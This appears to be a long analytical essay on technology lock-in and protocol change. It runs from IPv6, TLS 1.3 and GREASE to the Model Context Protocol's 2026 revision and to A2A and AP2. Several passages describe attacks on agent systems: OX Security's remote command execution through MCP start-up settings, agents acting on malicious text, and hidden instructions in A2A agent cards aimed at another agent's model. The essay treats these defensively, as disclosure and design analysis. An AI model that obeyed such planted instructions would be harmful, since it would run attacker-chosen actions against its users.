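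In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the Navy trials were badly controlled and that August Dvorak, who held the patent on the rival keyboard layout, had probably been involved in them. A more careful government test in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), they accepted that history shapes which technology people use, and that people may later regret a choice made with poor information. They counted such a choice as an economic failure only when a better option was known and available, and the gain from switching exceeded the cost. They thought this was rare, because somebody could usually make money by correcting it. For example, the owner of a better technology could pay early users to adopt it and recover the money later.

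Their objection weakens the claim that entrenchment usually traps people with the wrong technology, but it does not refute the control horn of the dilemma. If switching costs exceed the benefits, keeping the old technology is efficient in their sense, but the people it harms still suffer. Collingridge would say that somebody should have kept the switching costs low from the start.

The slow move to IPv6 partly supports Liebowitz and Margolis's argument. NAT let companies postpone an expensive change, and the price of staying on IPv4 has gradually begun to reflect the shortage of addresses. Since 2024 Amazon has charged its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, or about $44 a year. But nobody owns IPv6, so nobody could subsidise the first users and profit as its owner from later ones. The delay is a failure in their sense only if three decades of workarounds have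 cost more than moving earlier would have.

### A toy model of switching

A small model with invented numbers shows why so many companies waited. Suppose an organisation exchanges data with 100 partners, of which *n* use a new standard and the rest use an old one. Each partner is worth 1 on the old standard and 1.3 on the new. Switching subtracts 10 from the organisation's total value.

Suppose first that the two standards cannot communicate. An organisation that stays reaches only the 100 − *n* partners on the old standard, and one that switches reaches only the *n* on the new. Switching pays when

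1.3*n* − 10 > 100 − *n*,

which requires *n* to be at least 48.

Now suppose that translation lets everyone reach everyone at a value of 1, while two users of the new standard still get 1.3 from each other. Staying is worth 100 whatever the others do. Switching is worth 1.3*n* + (100 − *n*) − 10, so it pays when

0.3*n* > 10,

which requires *n* to be at least 34.

The switching threshold is the number of others who must have switched before switching is worthwhile for one more user. Translation lowers it from 48 to 34, but has a larger effect on the first and last organisations to switch.

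| Partners already on the new standard | Gain from switching without translation | Gain from switching with translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −110 | −10 |
| 34 | −31.8 | 0.2 |
| 48 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 120 | 20 |

Without translation, the first organisation to move loses 110, because it gives up all its partners and bears the switching cost. With translation, it loses only 10, so the transition is easier to start. But translation also reduces the pressure to finish the transition, because the last organisation on the old standard, which would otherwise be cut off, can still communicate with the others.

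If all the organisations switched together, each would end up with 120 instead of 100. But they may not switch, because none of them gains by going first. The joint launch of IPv6 addressed this problem by getting many large companies to start using it at the same time.

The figure of 1.3 overstates the benefit of IPv6, which did little that IPv4 could not do. If a partner is worth only 1 on the new standard, the threshold without translation rises to 56, and with translation switching is never worthwhile, however many others have switched. It then becomes worthwhile only if something else changes, such as a shortage that makes the old standard more expensive. Real organisations also have different thresholds, and the fast-growing networks that were short of IPv4 addresses had the most reason to switch early.

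A stalled transition can restart if the first step carries almost no risk. Thaler describes Explicit Congestion Notification, a feature that lets routers signal congestion by marking packets instead of dropping them. In the early 2000s some home routers crashed when they received these packets, firewalls began to strip the marks or block the packets, and adoption stopped. Later in the decade, Linux and Windows servers started to accept the feature when the other side requested it, without requesting it themselves, which carried almost no risk. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014, and makers of client software could then consider turning it on by default.

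### How TLS 1.3 came to resemble TLS 1.2

TLS connections begin with a handshake, in which a browser and a server agree on a version of the protocol and a way to encrypt their messages. Under TLS 1.2, published in 2008, the browser sends the highest version it supports, and the server replies with the highest version that both support. A server that supported only TLS 1.2 should therefore have answered a request for 1.3 with 1.2.

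Many servers broke the connection instead, as did some middleboxes, which are firewalls and other devices that inspect or alter traffic between the two ends. The design was sound, but programmers had implemented it badly, and the mistake stayed hidden for years because no browser sent a higher version number. Thomson and Pauly (2021) conclude from cases like this in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* that unused mechanisms fail most often. IPv6 had a related problem. Every IP packet starts with a version number, but engineers could not rely on it to distinguish IPv6 from IPv4 on Ethernet networks, so they had to give IPv6 packets a different outer label.

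Browsers could have dealt with a broken connection by trying again with TLS 1.2. But an attacker who can interrupt a connection can then force both sides onto the older version, without either noticing. The designers of TLS 1.3 chose to make the new handshake look like the old one. Eric Rescorla's specification, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2018), does this in several steps:

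1. The browser puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field, and lists the versions it really supports in a separate extension. An old server ignores the extension and carries on with TLS 1.2.
2. A server that supports TLS 1.3 also puts the number for TLS 1.2 in its old version field, and confirms 1.3 in an extension of its own.
3. The browser can include a session identifier, which TLS 1.2 used to resume an earlier connection. TLS 1.3 has no use for it, but the server sends it back so that the exchange resembles a resumed TLS 1.2 session.
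4. Both sides can send a message that in TLS 1.2 announced the start of encryption. In TLS 1.3 it has no effect, and the receiver discards it.

TLS 1.3 also encrypts more of the handshake, which leaves middleboxes less to inspect and misread.

In the toy model's terms, the first browser maker to adopt TLS 1.3 kept all its old partners. Each connection improved as soon as both ends supported the new version, whatever the networks between them ran. A few browser makers and large hosting companies could also bring TLS 1.3 to much of the web, whereas IPv6 needed work from internet providers all over the world. The lasting drawback of the disguise is that the old version field always contains the number for TLS 1.2, and the handshake carries other leftovers that exist only to get past faulty equipment.

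### GREASE

The new extension could eventually fail as the old version field had. If browsers sent the same short list of versions for ten years, somebody would write a server that accepted only that list. Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, compares an unused part of a protocol to a joint that has rusted shut. The server's mistake does no harm while every browser sends familiar values, so it spreads unnoticed until somebody needs a new value.

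GREASE keeps TLS open to new features by having browsers send meaningless values. The IETF reserved sets of numbers that will never stand for any real feature, including 16 for versions and 16 for encryption methods. A browser picks some at random and adds them to the lists it sends. A correct server ignores them, as it must ignore anything it doesn't recognise, and chooses from the real options. If a server wrongly rejects the message, its maker finds out while few people use that server. If a server selects one of the meaningless values, the browser must end the connection.

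GREASE's reserved numbers are spread out and chosen at random so that programmers cannot easily filter them out while still rejecting other unknown values. A browser should not retry without GREASE after a failure, because that would hide the fault. Benjamin also suggests keeping the position of the values fixed for a period such as one software release. If it changed with every connection, an automatic retry might succeed by luck and nobody would investigate the failure.

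Thomson and Pauly consider GREASE useful but superficial. It tests whether software ignores an unknown value, not whether it could handle a real new feature. It does not work for the old TLS method of sending a single highest version, because sending an invented higher number would claim support for a version that does not exist. It also needs enough companies willing to tolerate some broken connections. Thomson and Pauly prefer real use as protection. Email programs, for instance, have to handle new header fields because they encounter them all the time.

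Setting aside spare capacity does not achieve the same thing. IPv4's designers reserved an eighth of all addresses without giving them a purpose. Engineers later used half of them to send data to groups of machines. Nobody has managed to reclaim the other half, about 268 million addresses, even during the shortage, because too much equipment would have to change how it treats them.

An extension mechanism that has become unusable can sometimes be restored. Some servers for the domain name system, which turns website names into addresses, failed when they encountered an extension to it, so other software included a workaround for them. In 2019 the main software makers all removed the workaround on an agreed day. Coordinating this took enormous effort, and a small number of servers became unreachable for most users.

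### What carries over to agent protocols

The model's basic incentive also applies to agent protocols, where a better standard may go unused while everyone waits for others to adopt it. The model treats the switching cost as fixed, but AI systems that rewrite software may lower it.

Agent protocols should still be easier to change than IPv6. Most of them run as ordinary software on top of web protocols, so two parties can upgrade without replacing the network between them. They are also young. Thaler attributes the success of an early revision of HTTP mostly to how few people had implemented it. When the IETF revised the rules for web addresses in non-Latin scripts in 2008, it accepted breaking a few existing names because not many were in use. The Model Context Protocol is at a similar stage, and its maintainers have already revised it several times.

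Developers could also borrow GREASE's technique of sending meaningless optional fields from the start. GREASE relies on conventional software to discard what it does not recognise, but a language model that receives the whole message may try to interpret a meaningless field, or even act on it. Ordinary code would have to remove such fields before the model reads them.

Middleboxes pose a harder problem. A company may route its agents' messages through a gateway that inspects them and blocks the dangerous ones. If the gateway also rejects anything unfamiliar, it will obstruct new versions of a protocol, as firewalls obstructed TLS 1.3. Encrypting more of each message worked for TLS, but here it would prevent the gateway from inspecting the messages. Controlling agents this way can therefore make their protocols harder to change.

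Translation may also work less well for agents. IPv4 and IPv6 both carry packets from one address to another, and a website looks the same over either. Agents' messages may also contain permission to spend someone's money, or proof of who the agent works for. Thaler warns that software can often translate between formats but almost never between meanings. If the old standard has no equivalent for a spending limit, a translator must drop the limit or refuse the message. Running two standards also lets an attacker choose the weaker one.

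Safety features are a particularly difficult case. A standard that makes agents traceable mainly protects other people, so dealing with a partner over the new standard may be worth no more to the adopter than dealing with them over the old one. With full translation between the standards, switching would then never be worthwhile, even if all 100 partners had already switched. Somebody would have to make the old standard less attractive, perhaps a large platform that refuses untraceable agents or a government that fines their operators.

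## The Model Context Protocol, where one design was changed and one was kept

In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed the opening handshake and the sessions that remote connections had relied on. The change affected every client and server. By that April, Anthropic had declined to restrict how MCP starts programs on a user's own computer, although security researchers called the design dangerous. Both designs date from when MCP mainly connected one application to programs on the same machine.

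### What the protocol connects

MCP connects agents to tools, and only incidentally to one another. The user runs a host, such as a chat application or coding assistant, which works with a language model. Inside the host, a client manages the connection to a server, a program that offers tools such as a calendar or database search. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the open internet, explains that servers can also offer documents and other data. The model picks a tool, the client sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

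Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. A group of core maintainers now approves changes, and lead maintainers can veto them. McCaffrey (2026), who wrote *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, is a core maintainer and works at Microsoft. Developers usually build on a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that handles the protocol's messages, so a change to the official SDKs can reach many products at once.

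Adoption figures for MCP count different things, and most come from organisations that promote it. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion SDK downloads a month when it released the July revision. On the same day, Anthropic reported over 400 million in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) and described this as a fourfold increase during the year. Digital Applied's *MCP Dev Summit 2026 Readout* (2026) put the April figure at 110 million, so either use grew very fast in the spring or the counts cover different SDKs. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same code repeatedly when they build and test software.

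Counts of servers are much smaller. Anthropic put the number of active public servers at more than 10,000 in December 2025, according to Digital Applied's collection of MCP statistics. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found 21,643 in the protocol's public registry in August 2026, but 2,548 of these pointed to source code that was no longer there. Anthropic's directory for its Claude models lists just over 950. Servers that companies run privately do not appear in the registry, and nobody knows how many there are.

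### A tool call before and after the July revision

According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), MCP's designers first envisioned a desktop application connected to one program on the same computer. In that setting, it made sense for the two programs to open a connection, exchange details once and stay connected.

Suppose that an application wants to look up otters with a remote server's search tool, which is the example in the project's own announcements. Under the version of November 2025, this took several steps:

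1. The client sent an opening message with its name, its protocol version and the optional features it supported.
2. The server replied with the same details about itself, and issued a session identifier.
3. The client confirmed that it was ready.
4. If the client did not know which tools the server had, it requested a list.
5. The client sent the search, with the session identifier attached.

Under the July version, the client can send the search straight away. The request contains the protocol version and the client's details, and short labels in front of the message give the operation and the tool's name. A client can first send a discovery request to check what the server supports, but it does not have to.

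| What the client and server need to do | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a protocol version | Once, in the opening handshake | In every request |
| Reach the right machine | Every request must reach the session's data | Any of the server's machines can answer |
| Keep track of earlier calls | The server looks up the session | The model passes an identifier from one call to the next |
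| Get the user's confirmation | The server sends a question over a connection that stays open | The server returns the question, and the client repeats the request with the answer |

As an example of the third row, a shop's server can create a basket and return its number, which the model then includes whenever it adds an item. The server still stores the basket, but the protocol no longer manages the link between calls. The project's maintainers prefer this arrangement partly because the model can see the number and use it with other tools, whereas the old sessions hid the identifier from the model.

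Sessions became a problem when companies started to run MCP servers for large numbers of remote users. A large service runs on many machines, and a load balancer spreads requests among them. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless Updates* explains that a session tied the client to the machine that held the session in memory. Operators had to either make the load balancer send each client back to the same machine or keep sessions in a database that all the machines could read.

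Few users benefited from this work. In an interview with Arcade, a company that helps firms adopt MCP, McCaffrey said that 40 to 50% of the protocol messages on Microsoft's servers were overhead from opening sessions and listing tools. About 90% of uses did not need the features that sessions made possible. Host applications also implemented sessions differently, so a server that relied on sessions could work with one application and fail with another. The percentages are Microsoft's internal figures, and other operators may have had different experiences.

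An independent test supports the complaint about delay. Varshney (2026), in *The Cost of Saying Hello*, timed how long a client takes to confirm that a server offers the tool it wants. On a simulated network where a message and its reply take 50 milliseconds, the old version needed three exchanges and 230 milliseconds, and the new one needed two exchanges and 122 milliseconds. The difference was greater when the client returned to a server it already knew, because the old version repeated the whole process. The new one took 64 milliseconds with default settings, or 7 milliseconds if the client remembered which version the server used. Varshney used very small test servers on a single computer, so the number of exchanges is a more reliable guide to other systems than the exact times.

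The revision did not reduce how much text a model has to read about its tools. Varshney calculates that a list of 200 tools takes up about 15,600 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A client can now keep the list instead of fetching it again, but this helps little when an agent visits many unfamiliar servers.

### What the revision broke

A client and a server cannot communicate if one uses only the July version and the other uses only an older one. Priyadarshini (2026) concludes in *MCP is going stateless, and the upgrade breaks in both directions* that developers have to support both versions.

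The developers most affected were those who had built on sessions. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* points out that a gateway that sorted requests by session identifier needs new code. Developers who had used an experimental feature for long-running tasks also have to rewrite that code. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the effect on online advertising, where firms had already built servers for agents. Clients also lost the ability to resume a connection that fails while a server is returning a result, and now have to send the request again.

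For many others, the official SDKs handled most of the work. GitHub (2026), which runs a server that lets agents work with its code-hosting service, removed its session database and the code that inspected the contents of each request. Its SDK serves both old and new clients. Sam Morrow, who runs the server and is also an MCP maintainer, told Arcade that he found "nothing but wins". Sun (2026), in *Safely Rolling Out the July 28 MCP Update with agentgateway*, moved two servers by first sending a small share of traffic to the new version, and could switch back immediately. Clients used the same address throughout.

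This is the dual-stack approach used for IPv6, but in software that a developer can update in one place. Clear errors also help. In Varshney's tests, clients of both MCP versions refused a server that claimed to support only an invented future version, and the July version's error listed the versions the server did support, so a client can find out why a connection failed and choose another version. According to Daniel Vaughan's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, automatically switches to the old handshake when a server rejects its new-style request. The designers of TLS 1.3 avoided this kind of retry because attackers could exploit it, but the danger is smaller for MCP when TLS already protects the connection from interference.

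In December 2025, the maintainers laid out their plan for removing sessions. They froze a release candidate on 21 May 2026 and published the final version on 28 July, which gave SDK and client developers nearly ten weeks to test the candidate on real workloads. The four best-supported SDKs, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, were ready on the day of release.

The whole process took about eight months, compared with more than thirty years for IPv6. The problem was foreseeable, because web services had long avoided tying users to one machine. Nick Cooper, another core maintainer, said in the release announcement that the new version draws on decades of experience with web protocols. But in 2024 the designers were mostly connecting programs on one computer, where the problem did not arise. Their choice was reasonable for that use, and it became a mistake when other people used the protocol differently.

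### How much of the ecosystem has moved

The speed of the decision is well documented, but the speed of migration is harder to track because the MCP project has no shared system for collecting usage data, as Delimarsky (2026) acknowledges in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*. The maintainers therefore cannot measure what share of servers or requests has moved to the new version.

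The Agentic AI Foundation claims in *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* that the ecosystem adopted the revision almost immediately. Its evidence is announcements from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Amazon, many of which had helped to test the revision. Varshney, who ran the tests on 10 August, wrote that nearly all deployed MCP software still used the old handshake. Both accounts can be true, because large operators had the new version running within days, while the thousands of smaller servers and clients mostly had not changed.

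Other evidence from the summer suggests a slow start outside the large operators. GitHub had handled more than 100,000 requests on the new version by the time of the Arcade interview, but without the total number of requests, that figure is little guide to the version's share. Anthropic wrote on release day that support would reach its Claude products "soon". At the end of August, Codex CLI used the new version only for servers where the user had switched it on. Later in the year, the Agentic AI Foundation reported that daily MCP users at Railway, a cloud hosting company, had grown by more than 500% between July and August, but this does not show which version people used or whether the revision caused the growth.

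Old servers can stay in use for years if clients keep supporting them, because their owners have little reason to switch to the new version, as in the toy model of switching. The total work required by the revision is therefore still unknown, since SDK maintainers will have to support two versions for as long as the old servers last.

### OX Security's objection to the local connection

MCP also supports local connections, in which the host starts the server as a program on the same computer and exchanges messages with it directly. The host starts the server by running a command from a configuration setting. This works as intended when a trusted person wrote the setting, but anyone else who can influence it can choose what the computer runs.

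In April 2026, OX Security, which sells software security products, published a report on this titled *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. Its researchers found products that let outsiders influence the setting, including coding assistants that could act on malicious text and web interfaces for building agents. They ran commands on six live commercial platforms and submitted a test package to 11 directories of MCP servers, nine of which accepted it. The work led to at least ten entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, all rated high or critical.

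OX estimated that the weakness affected software with more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations in total. OX's figures probably overstate the danger, because installing an MCP SDK does not by itself expose a computer. A product that keeps outside input away from its start-up settings, as OX advises, is not open to the attack. The ten catalogued vulnerabilities are better evidence, because they show that developers of quite different products made the same mistake, though not how common the mistake is.

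According to OX, its researchers repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the problem at its source. They proposed that the official SDKs run only commands that were on an approved list or declared in advance in a server's published description. Anthropic declined, saying that the behaviour was expected, that the design was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking the input. It did not object to publication. OX then approached individual projects and made more than 30 disclosures. Its list of ten vulnerabilities marked three as patched.

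Nobody seems to have independently audited the exposure. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* repeats OX's estimates and adds that Anthropic still maintained the reference SDKs after giving up control of the protocol. The best counter-argument there comes from a reader who described himself as a developer of agent software. He argued that restricting the start-up command achieves little if an attacker can persuade somebody to install a malicious server, because the attacker can put the harmful code in the server itself. He also argued that a list of permitted commands short enough to be safe would stop many legitimate servers from starting.

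That argument is convincing for malicious servers in a directory. It is weaker when an outsider alters the settings of a product that was only supposed to run trusted servers, because a restriction in the SDK could block the attack before anything ran. But OX's findings suggest that such a restriction would be incomplete, since some of the vulnerable products already had approved lists or other protections and the researchers got around them. Anthropic had some reason to doubt the proposed fix. It is harder to see why it didn't offer a partial fix, such as an SDK that refused unlisted commands unless the developer turned the restriction off.

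Kraishan's census gives another reason for caution about large estimates. It used an automated scanner to search the source code of 14,353 MCP servers for eight kinds of weakness, including code that might let outsiders run commands. That weakness is related to the problem OX described but occurs inside the server, after it has started. Kraishan checked 42 findings of this kind by hand, and only seven were genuine. After a correction for false alarms, the share of servers with any weakness the census rated as severe fell from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Most of those servers had a different problem: they accepted connections from the network without checking who was connecting.

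The July revision did not change the local start-up design. The Model Context Protocol project's list of changes includes stricter checks on how remote users log in and a way for clients to find out which version a local server uses, but nothing that restricts the commands a host may run. Anthropic could still have tightened the SDKs separately, since that would not appear in a list of changes to the specification.

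### Who gained and who paid

The maintainers made the more disruptive change and Anthropic turned down what looks like the smaller one, which is the opposite of what we would expect from entrenchment alone. Sessions and the handshake were part of nearly every remote connection, and removing them made old and new software incompatible. The restriction that OX wanted would have affected only local servers, and mainly those with unusual start-up commands.

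The companies that suffered most from sessions also had the power to remove them. Microsoft and GitHub ran large servers, paid for the extra machines and databases, and had staff among the maintainers. They also knew what success would look like, because other web services already ran without sessions. Both they and smaller developers bore the costs of removing sessions, but the large operators could expect to recover theirs from simpler systems.

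Fixing the start-up design would have protected Anthropic's reputation, but most of the direct benefits would have gone to people outside the project. If an attacker takes over a computer through a badly built product, the product's users lose their data and its developer has to repair it. Anthropic would have had to write the fix, answer complaints from people whose servers no longer started, and accept some responsibility for a problem it attributed to others.

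The worked decision from the start of this subject can include both the division of costs and the doubt about the remedy. Let *s* be the share of the eventual costs that the maintainers would bear themselves. Acting then pays for them when

*s* × *p* × *q* × (*h* + *C*) > 1.

Suppose the harm is certain, so *p* is 1, and the harm plus the cost of late change comes to 20. If the proposed fix has a 30% chance of working and the maintainers would bear a tenth of the costs, the left side is 0.1 × 1 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.6, and they do nothing. For everybody together the figure is 6, so the fix is well worth trying. Doubling either the maintainers' share of the costs or the chance that the fix works raises their figure to 1.2, and they act. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that either legal liability for damage or better evidence about the fix could have changed the decision.

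Entrenchment may still have played a part. Developers start local servers in many different ways, and without telemetry nobody could tell Anthropic how many of these servers an approved list would break. A restriction in the first SDK of November 2024 would have broken nothing. However, Anthropic's stated reason for keeping the design was that it worked as intended, and the company would presumably have given the same answer to a less disruptive proposal.

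Collingridge's account of corrigibility has a gap here, because people must agree that something is a mistake before they can correct it. OX and Anthropic agreed on how the software behaved but disagreed about who should prevent the harm, and more research into the software would not have settled that. By contrast, Midgley's defence of leaded petrol rested on missing evidence, which somebody could in principle have collected.

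Leaving the problem to individual developers also creates more work overall. One change in the SDKs would have reached every product that updated them. Without it, each developer has to learn of the danger and add a check, and new developers can keep making the old mistake. OX has a commercial interest in making this point because it sells protection against such mistakes, but the point seems right. Anthropic's position would be stronger if the SDKs made the safe choice the default and left developers responsible for departing from it.

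### Whether a deprecation rule helps

Before 2026 the project had no consistent way to retire part of the protocol. The maintainers added a method for sending messages in batches in March 2025, then removed it in June without a notice period. Another feature remained in the protocol with no removal date, though it was marked "deprecated", meaning that developers should stop using it. At a meeting in March 2026, large companies complained that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt".

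Delimarsky's policy, which took effect with the July revision, requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. The maintainers must describe a replacement or explain that none is necessary, and the best-supported SDKs must mark the feature as deprecated in their code. Removal is never automatic, so the maintainers can wait longer if many people still depend on the feature. The July revision started the clock for three features:

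- Roots, with which a client tells a server which folders it may work in.
- Sampling, with which a server can use the client's language model.
- Logging, with which a server sends diagnostic messages to the client.

The maintainers now promise a year's notice for smaller changes, but developers did not get that for the change to the handshake and sessions. They had the ten weeks of testing and continued support for old versions in the SDKs. When the Model Context Protocol project published the release candidate, it argued that this change needed a "clean break" and that the new rule should make similar breaks unnecessary in future.

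The rule should make planned changes easier, because developers can replace a feature during their normal updates instead of in a hurry. How much easier depends on how long the SDKs keep supporting old versions, which Delimarsky leaves open. If an SDK supported only the newest version, a developer who rarely updated could go from a release before the deprecation to one after the removal without seeing the warning. Developers who do not use an official SDK may also get no warning.

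There is also a longer-term risk. McCaffrey presents the rule as a guarantee that large companies can build on MCP with confidence, but the more they build, the more they will have to alter when something fundamental turns out to be wrong. A promise of stability can therefore make small changes easier while making a large one harder.

In practice, the notice period will often be longer than twelve months. In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol project adopted a schedule of two releases a year, on the last Tuesdays of March and September. Maintainers can't remove a feature until the first release after its notice ends. Notice for Roots, Sampling and Logging ends on 28 July 2027, so the September release is the first that could omit them. A feature deprecated in the next release, planned for 30 March 2027, would still be under notice at the release due on 28 March 2028, so it would have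 to stay until that September, almost 18 months after it was deprecated.

The policy allows the maintainers to shorten the notice to 90 days for urgent security problems. Removing a feature can still take longer, because both the deprecation and the removal normally wait for a scheduled release. If researchers reported a dangerous feature in April 2027, the maintainers could deprecate it in September and remove it in March 2028, eleven months after the report. They could avoid the delay by publishing an extra version.

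The faster route is also limited to vulnerabilities that have a published security advisory or that attackers have already exploited, and it applies only if nobody can reduce the risk while the feature stays in place. The second condition would have mattered in the OX dispute, because Anthropic's position was that developers could reduce the risk by checking their input. On that view, the start-up design would not have qualified for urgent removal, however many products were vulnerable. People who disagreed about responsibility would also have disagreed about whether the emergency rule applied.

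Even so, the deprecation rule would not have prevented the repair that OX proposed. An approved list in the SDKs adds a restriction to the code and removes nothing from the specification, and the policy does not govern changes to the SDKs' functions. Anthropic could have released the repair within days. The rule delays urgent repairs only when a feature is so unsafe that it has to be removed from the protocol.

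The rule also does not cover changes that server owners make. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public registry and found that owners of 40.6% of them had rewritten a description or changed a destination without changing the identifiers that users rely on. Many of these edits were probably harmless. But 370 servers had their connection moved to a different host under the same name, and MCP does not alert clients that have already installed a server to such a move. The registry also keeps no record of changes to the tools themselves. A company may therefore be using something different from the server it approved months earlier. Making a system easy to change can weaken control over it when the people who depend on it do not find out about the changes.

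## Agent-to-agent and payment standards, and the timing of agreement

MCP connects an agent to a tool. Agents that belong to different companies can communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. A company that delegates work this way depends on software it does not run and cannot inspect. A2A standardizes how agents pass work to each other but leaves open what an agent may do with the authority it receives. Payment standards have to address that question because banks and merchants want proof that a customer agreed to pay.

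### How one agent hands a task to another

Suppose a travel company's agent needs a toll-free driving route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport, and another company runs an agent that plans routes. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, uses a similar example. The exchange takes several steps:

1. The route company publishes an agent card, a file at a standard address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in.
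2. The travel agent reads the card and picks the first connection method on it that it supports. It can also get cards from a catalogue.
3. The travel agent sends its request in ordinary language, with a label for the version of A2A it uses.
4. The route agent opens a task and returns the task's identification number. For a simple request, it can just send the answer.
5. The travel agent follows the task by checking its status, keeping a connection open for updates, or giving an address for notifications.
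6. The route agent returns the route and marks the task as completed. A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected, and after that it accepts no more messages.

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, neither agent needs access to the other's memory, tools or internal plans. This protects trade secrets and lets each company rebuild its agent without consulting the other. It also prevents the travel company from seeing how the route agent did the work or whether it passed part of the job to a third company.

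### What A2A leaves open about authority

A2A keeps a fairly good record of the work itself. Each task has a number, a status and a history of messages, and the receiving agent must check that a caller is allowed to see a task before revealing anything about it. Companies can sign their agent cards so that readers can detect changes, but signing is optional. Ghumare points out that a valid signature does not show that the company behind the card deserves trust. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, or hide instructions in the card's text for the other agent's model to read.

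The record of who permitted the work is much less detailed. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of a repair agent trying to restart a company's live payment service. Under A2A, the agent can pause its task and request authorization. If the caller is also an agent working for somebody else, it can pause its own task and pass the request up until it reaches a person. But A2A does not define what the person's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it.

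A2A requests also have no field for the operation the caller wants, so the repair agent has to infer it from the wording of the message. MCP requests include the tool's name, so a company can block a tool by name, but a filter on A2A messages has no such name to check.

The specification forbids an agent from treating the pause itself as permission, or from assuming that one approval covers later messages in the same task. It leaves everything else to the agent's developer, whoever issues the credentials, or an optional extension to A2A. AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started, suggests an extension in which the caller names the operation in advance, and the receiving agent uses this only to narrow what the caller could already do. Nobody has registered such an extension. AGNTCY has an interest in drawing attention to the gap because it offers identity software that would fill part of it, but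 it quotes the specification's own wording.

In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) recommend records that let investigators reconstruct how authority passed from one agent to another, and permissions that people can revoke when an agent's behavior changes. They warn that early choices about identity and responsibility will compound. A2A's task numbers would help an investigator work out what happened, but not who had approved it. A commentary published by O'Reilly adds that a company can replace the model inside an agent without changing its card. Other companies' agents would keep sending it work, with no sign that its behavior might have changed.

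Leaving authority undefined keeps options open, as Collingridge advised. But companies that need approvals today have to build their own systems for them. If many do so, a later common standard will have to replace all those systems.

### From Google's protocol to a shared foundation

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members. Two months later IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) into A2A. According to BeeAI's *ACP A2A migration guide*, ACP's users had to install a different software library and rewrite the code that described their agents and processed messages. A2A was only four months old then, so the merger probably affected far fewer programs than it would today.

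The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026, and it broke software written for version 0.3. The developers had replaced the single address on the agent card with a list, renamed the task states and changed how a program recognises the type of a message. Microsoft told users of its agent software that the move was a breaking change for agents that send work and agents that receive it.

A2A's maintainers let users migrate gradually instead of forcing them all to switch at once, as Sam Betts, an engineer at Cisco, explained in a conference talk. An agent can list addresses for both versions on its card, and the software kits include a compatibility mode. The kits came out at different times, and the JavaScript one reached general release on 22 July, four months after the specification was frozen. If a field is renamed in future, the specification will keep the old name until the next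 major version. Unlike MCP's rule, this sets no minimum number of months.

On 17 August 2026, A2A moved again, from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already housed MCP. In *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), the foundation argues that direct competitors will rely only on a protocol that none of them controls. The foundation had fewer than 40 members at its launch in December 2025, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), and it had 146 by late February. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reports 247 members in mid-August, after Visa, Wells Fargo and Alibaba joined.

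Members have unequal power. The Agentic AI Foundation limits its top tier, Platinum, to eight companies. PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI* lists them as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the foundation, each has a guaranteed seat on the governing board, full votes on key decisions, and influence over the budget and the approval of new projects. Each also appoints one member of the technical committee that reviews new projects. Associate members have no vote. The foundation's price list of December 2025 put Platinum membership at $350,000 for companies already in the Linux Foundation and $370,000 for others. Gold members paid $200,000 or $220,000, and Silver members paid according to their number of employees.

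These rules mainly govern the foundation's money and its choice of projects. A2A's developers still discuss protocol changes in their own technical meetings, which they publish. Even so, the eight companies mostly build or host agents, so a disruptive change will burden them directly, while the people whose money an agent misspends have no reserved seat. The same split between those burdened by a change and those harmed without it may have discouraged Anthropic from restricting MCP's start-up commands.

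### How a payment protocol proves consent

A2A does not handle payments. Google Cloud and PayPal are adding them through the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which runs alongside it. In the version that Google published in September 2025, AP2 records a shopper's consent in digitally signed files called mandates. For a purchase that the shopper approves in person, it works like this:

1. The shopper tells an agent what to look for, and the agent finds it at a merchant.
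2. The merchant lists the items, price and delivery terms in a cart and signs it, which commits the merchant to those terms.
3. The shopper reviews the cart and approves it. The shopper's device signs it with a secret key, which produces a Cart Mandate.
4. The bank and card network receive a separate Payment Mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

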